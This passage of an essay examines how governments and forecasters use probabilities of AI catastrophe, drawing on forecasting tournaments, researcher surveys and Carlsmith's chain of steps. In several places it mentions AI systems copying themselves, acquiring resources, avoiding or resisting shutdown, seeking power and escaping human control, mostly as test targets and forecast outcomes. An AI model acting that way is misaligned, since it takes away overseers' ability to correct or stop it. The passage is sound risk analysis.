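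A government that won't put a number on the risk of AI catastrophe still has to judge whether the risk is high enough to act on. Suppose a licensing rule would cost £10 billion and reduce the risk by a tenth, and the government values avoiding the catastrophe at £100 trillion. The rule's expected benefit exceeds its cost if the risk is above 10 billion ÷ (0.1 × 100 trillion), or 0.1%. A minister who accepts these figures but rejects the rule may be acting as if the risk is lower than that. She may also have another reason, such as a belief that companies have a right to build what they like. But if she would accept the rule at some higher level of risk, she has judged that the risk is below that level.

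Masrani answers that people can't make decisions by calculating expected value alone. Even to choose a drink at breakfast, someone has to decide which options and consequences to consider and what numbers to give them, and making those choices by calculation too would lead to an endless regress. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he recommends proposing ideas, criticising them and acting on the one that best survives. This is a sensible description of how people often decide, but critics of a minister's rule will say it is too expensive or too weak, and whether they are right depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is.

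The example also shows that p(doom) is not enough for policy, because the minister needs to know how much the rule would reduce the risk. One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated this with asteroids. If we were certain to divert any dangerous asteroid, the probability of extinction by asteroid would be almost zero, but it would be foolish to cancel the programme that diverts them. With AI, it is hard even to say what would happen without safety measures, since companies want controllable products anyway. An expert can still give one credence for a world with the rule and another for a world without it, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here. These credences would be hard to justify, but they would address the minister's question.

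Paul Christiano, a researcher who had just joined OpenAI's board, made a conditional claim of this kind in September 2026. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without more robust alignment (methods for making AI act as intended), "I expect we will permanently lose control of it" (quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, 2026). Other people can test the robustness of current methods more easily than they can check an overall p(doom).

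### Reasons that citizens can check

Narayanan and Kapoor also make the political argument that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, unlike someone who offers odds on a horse race. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government bans companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it should be able to explain the ban to people who would have benefited from the models, and citing a forecaster's estimate of 5% does not explain it. They therefore put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. They do not examine whether forecasters might underestimate the risk.

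This is the strongest part of their case, because it would apply even to a forecaster who happened to be right. But governments also need to justify inaction. A company that builds a dangerous system exposes people who never agreed to the risk, and they can reasonably ask why the government allowed it. Drug companies have to provide the evidence for new medicines. Axios observes that a 10% p(doom) inside an AI laboratory can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while almost nobody would accept a 10% risk from a plane or a drug. By that standard, developers should have to show that their systems are safe enough.

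Developers can't prove that the risk of extinction is below one in a million, though, any more than Rasmussen's team could prove its core melt figure. Neither supporters nor opponents of restrictions can give citizens a proven number. Citizens can still ask both sides for reasons that others can examine, such as how systems behaved in tests, what went wrong in past incidents and how a proposed rule would prevent similar failures.

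Narayanan and Kapoor's advice must also meet this standard. They wrote that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. A reader objected that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and Hickman asked how large the increase would be. They could defend their claim without a number, since people can sometimes tell that a policy will make things worse without knowing how bad things already are. But they would have to argue for it, and the 2024 essay leaves that argument to later essays.

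Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, and argues that people can stay in control of it without drastic policies. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, and objects to setting some risks aside as "speculative". By May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were relying less on the argument that forecasts are unreliable. Their essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* recommends making society more resilient instead of intervening in this way. In a passage quoted by Stephen Downes, they object that extraordinary interventions restrict people because of harms that haven't happened, limit the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible, and bypass normal government. The last two objections would apply even if someone had a reliable estimate of the risk, although a high enough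 estimate would make them hard to maintain.

They have also begun to allow for a sudden change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says their framework is correct unless there is a break with the past, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves, and that people should take this possibility seriously. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organization that will collect evidence on such a break. They describe alignment as one of many defences against AI risks. They have not withdrawn their criticism of the probabilities, and their list of foundational essays still includes the one from 2024.

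Company leaders increasingly argue from uncertainty as well. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in September 2026 that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". In *The men building AI want us to fear it*, Samrat X and Manoj Sharma (2026) note that Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have all backed calls to slow AI down, perhaps for selfish reasons. But they warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The leaders' warnings may be true even if their motives are selfish, but such motives are a reason to ask for evidence that outsiders can check, as regulators do with drug companies.

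Some advice to governments avoids p(doom) altogether. LawAI, a legal research group, argues for keeping options open because there is a "real possibility" of transformative AI within ten years and nobody knows what form it will take. *Radical Optionality* adds that uncertainty tempts governments to wait, and that waiting has its own risks. "Real possibility" is still a judgement of probability, but people who would say 5% and people who would say 50% can both accept it. That may be enough to justify inspectors and emergency plans, which are useful at either figure, but it does not settle whether to halt the development of the most powerful models for several years. A halt might be sensible if the risk of catastrophe is 10% and a terrible waste if it is one in a million.

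## What forecasts of AI risk have shown so far

The most careful attempt to collect credences in AI catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They revised their forecasts in teams over four stages, and could win prizes for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives the median forecasts for AI:

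| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of people within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts thought extinction by 2100 about eight times as probable as the superforecasters did, and four months of discussion hardly changed this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the forecasters were Bayesians carefully sifting the evidence, but less puzzling if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts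 for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. This bias may be part of the explanation, but even ideal Bayesians with different priors can go on disagreeing until they see enough data, and the discussion gave the forecasters very little new data.

The experts were also an unusual group. Commenters on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. The 3% is the median forecast of about thirty people who were willing to spend months on the subject, and other AI researchers might have given a different figure.

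Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, so the institute rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say. Those who did this best were less worried. The top fifth of superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.088% for extinction by 2100, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, gave 0.24%. This is weak evidence that the lower numbers are right, because a person can predict a consensus perfectly even when it is wrong. The superforecasters also scored better only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often talk to each other.

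The two groups agreed more about which prevention efforts to fund. Both gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, even though the superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity.

### Looking for a question that would change minds

In the spring of 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week debate, held online and in video calls, between 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well.

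The concerned group's median credence in an existential catastrophe (extinction or a near-permanent collapse) by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their figures, three said they did so because governments and the public were starting to take AI seriously.

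The participants also looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their credences as much as possible. They suggested about 250 and made forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if the answer were yes, because they wanted demonstrations rather than theories, and the concerned group would worry less if it were no, because AI would have advanced for years without showing these abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

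Part of the reason is arithmetic, as in Hickman's example of the power grid. If a sceptic has a credence of 0.1% in catastrophe and says that a yes from METR would raise it to 1%, she can give a yes a probability of at most 10%. If she thinks a yes is more likely than that, it cannot raise her credence as far as 1%.

The questions that mattered most to the concerned group were about whether alignment research would succeed, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and AI systems harmfully seeking power. Neither side expected to learn much from AI's effect on the economy over the next few years, or from most measures of what AI can do. For a related paper, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people to produce 75 more questions about AI risk.

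Capabilities mattered so little because the groups already agreed about them. The sceptics gave a 90% probability that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow and how fast. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups thought it fairly likely that AI would do severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction, population collapse or widespread misery. The median probabilities were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

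This disagreement reflects a reference class problem. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both records are real, and it is hard to imagine an observation before 2030 that would show which one applies to AI.

Most of the questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* resolve in 2030. Even then, the two sides may interpret the same answer differently. If an AI "resists being shut down", someone who expects danger may picture a system defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a harmless test that technically meets the definition.

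### Does being right about progress help?

Some of the tournament's forecasts can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about how well AI would do on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
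| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But faster progress in language models explains all four, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

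Experts did worse than superforecasters where technology advanced slowly. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The climate experts' overestimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was also larger. Both climate and AI experts expected faster change than superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate. Across all resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended recent trends.

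The institute had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their long-term forecasts. The most accurate participants were not clearly more or less worried about AI than the others.

In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that human-level AI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even when both groups made the same assumption about the speed of progress, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters'. A forecaster who underestimated AI's progress on the Olympiad has a reason to raise her p(doom), but most of the disagreement is about whether a very capable AI would escape control and whether people could stop it, and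 a mathematics test doesn't measure either.

### Thousands of researchers and a lecture audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group in California. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers, so a newspaper can accurately report either "one in twenty" or "one in six". Only about 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

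Wording also affected the answers. AI Impacts asked other researchers in the survey how likely the same outcome was to result from people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10%. This figure and the 5% median for the first question can't both be right, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Different people answered each question, so no single researcher was incoherent, but if the researchers as a group bet at both medians, Ramsey's bookmaker could guarantee a profit against them.

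When the institute asked members of the general public for the odds of extinction, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. One of its employees thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the format, which is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter.

In March 2026, Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in which Soares argued that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9% in about an hour. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. The audience had chosen to come, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, the contrast with the sceptics,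 who hardly changed their estimates in 80 hours, suggests that arguments mostly affect people who have not heard them before.

### Carlsmith's chain

Forecasters can estimate the probability of each step towards catastrophe, assuming the earlier steps have happened, instead of giving one overall number. Reactor engineers do this with event trees, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith did it in 2021 for AI catastrophe by 2070.

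| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than attractive versions that would seek power in unintended ways | 40% | 21% |
| Some of these systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage or the equivalent | 65% | 14% |
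| They end up disempowering nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith later raised his total to about 10%. Small changes to the steps can shift it that much. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five makes the total 12%, and subtracting ten from each makes it 1.8%. Few people could say whether their credence in the third step should be 40% or 50%. The chain's advantage is that critics can see which step to dispute.

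When several people estimate the probability of each step in the chain, the result also depends on how we combine their estimates. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps. Eve gives each a probability of 90%, and Frank gives each 10%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's steps (81% and 1%), then take the ordinary average | 41% |
| Average the answers to each step (50% and 50%), then multiply | 25% |
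| Multiply each person's steps, then take the geometric mean, √(0.81 × 0.01) | 9% |

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* used 42 people's probability estimates for the steps in a version of Carlsmith's chain. Multiplying the average estimates gave an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an AI that escapes control, once human-level AI exists. The essay then built 5,000 artificial chains, taking each step's probability from a randomly chosen respondent. About half the chains gave a risk below 3%, and about one in twenty gave 50% or more. The geometric mean of all 5,000 risks was 1.6%, which the essay presents as the best estimate.

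The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average, although the essay attributes it to taking uncertainty into account. When we draw each step's probability independently, the ordinary average of the products equals the product of the averages, so the 5,000 chains should also average about 18.7%. Someone who thinks each chain is equally likely to be right should use that figure as her overall credence. A geometric mean gives very low estimates great influence. If 99 people said 10% and one said one in a trillion, the geometric mean would be about 7.8%, while the ordinary average would be 9.9%.

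Drawing each step from a different person also ignores that people who are pessimistic about one step are often pessimistic about the others. In the example, it would mix Eve's answers with Frank's and lower the average from 41% to 25%. This may partly explain why the 42 respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly for the overall risk. The essay is right, however, that the spread of the chains matters. Research that showed whether we are in a low-risk or a high-risk case would be worth far more than a more precise average.

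### Smaller disasters

Some recent studies apply the same approach to harms that are easier to observe. In December 2025 the non-profit SaferAI published nine models of cyberattacks. Each divides an attack into steps and uses expert estimates of how an AI with a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. Companies and insurers have records of cyberattacks, so people can check at least parts of these models against them.

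The Forecasting Research Institute did something similar for biology in 2025, asking experts how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed over 100,000. The median answer was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if a language model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The typical expert did not expect a model to do this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025.

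By their own account, these experts should have estimated the risk to be about five times as high as they did. The accuracy of the 1.5% figure is much harder to check. Ten years without such an epidemic would have a probability of 86% if the annual risk were 1.5% and 97% if it were 0.3%, so that outcome would barely favour the lower figure.
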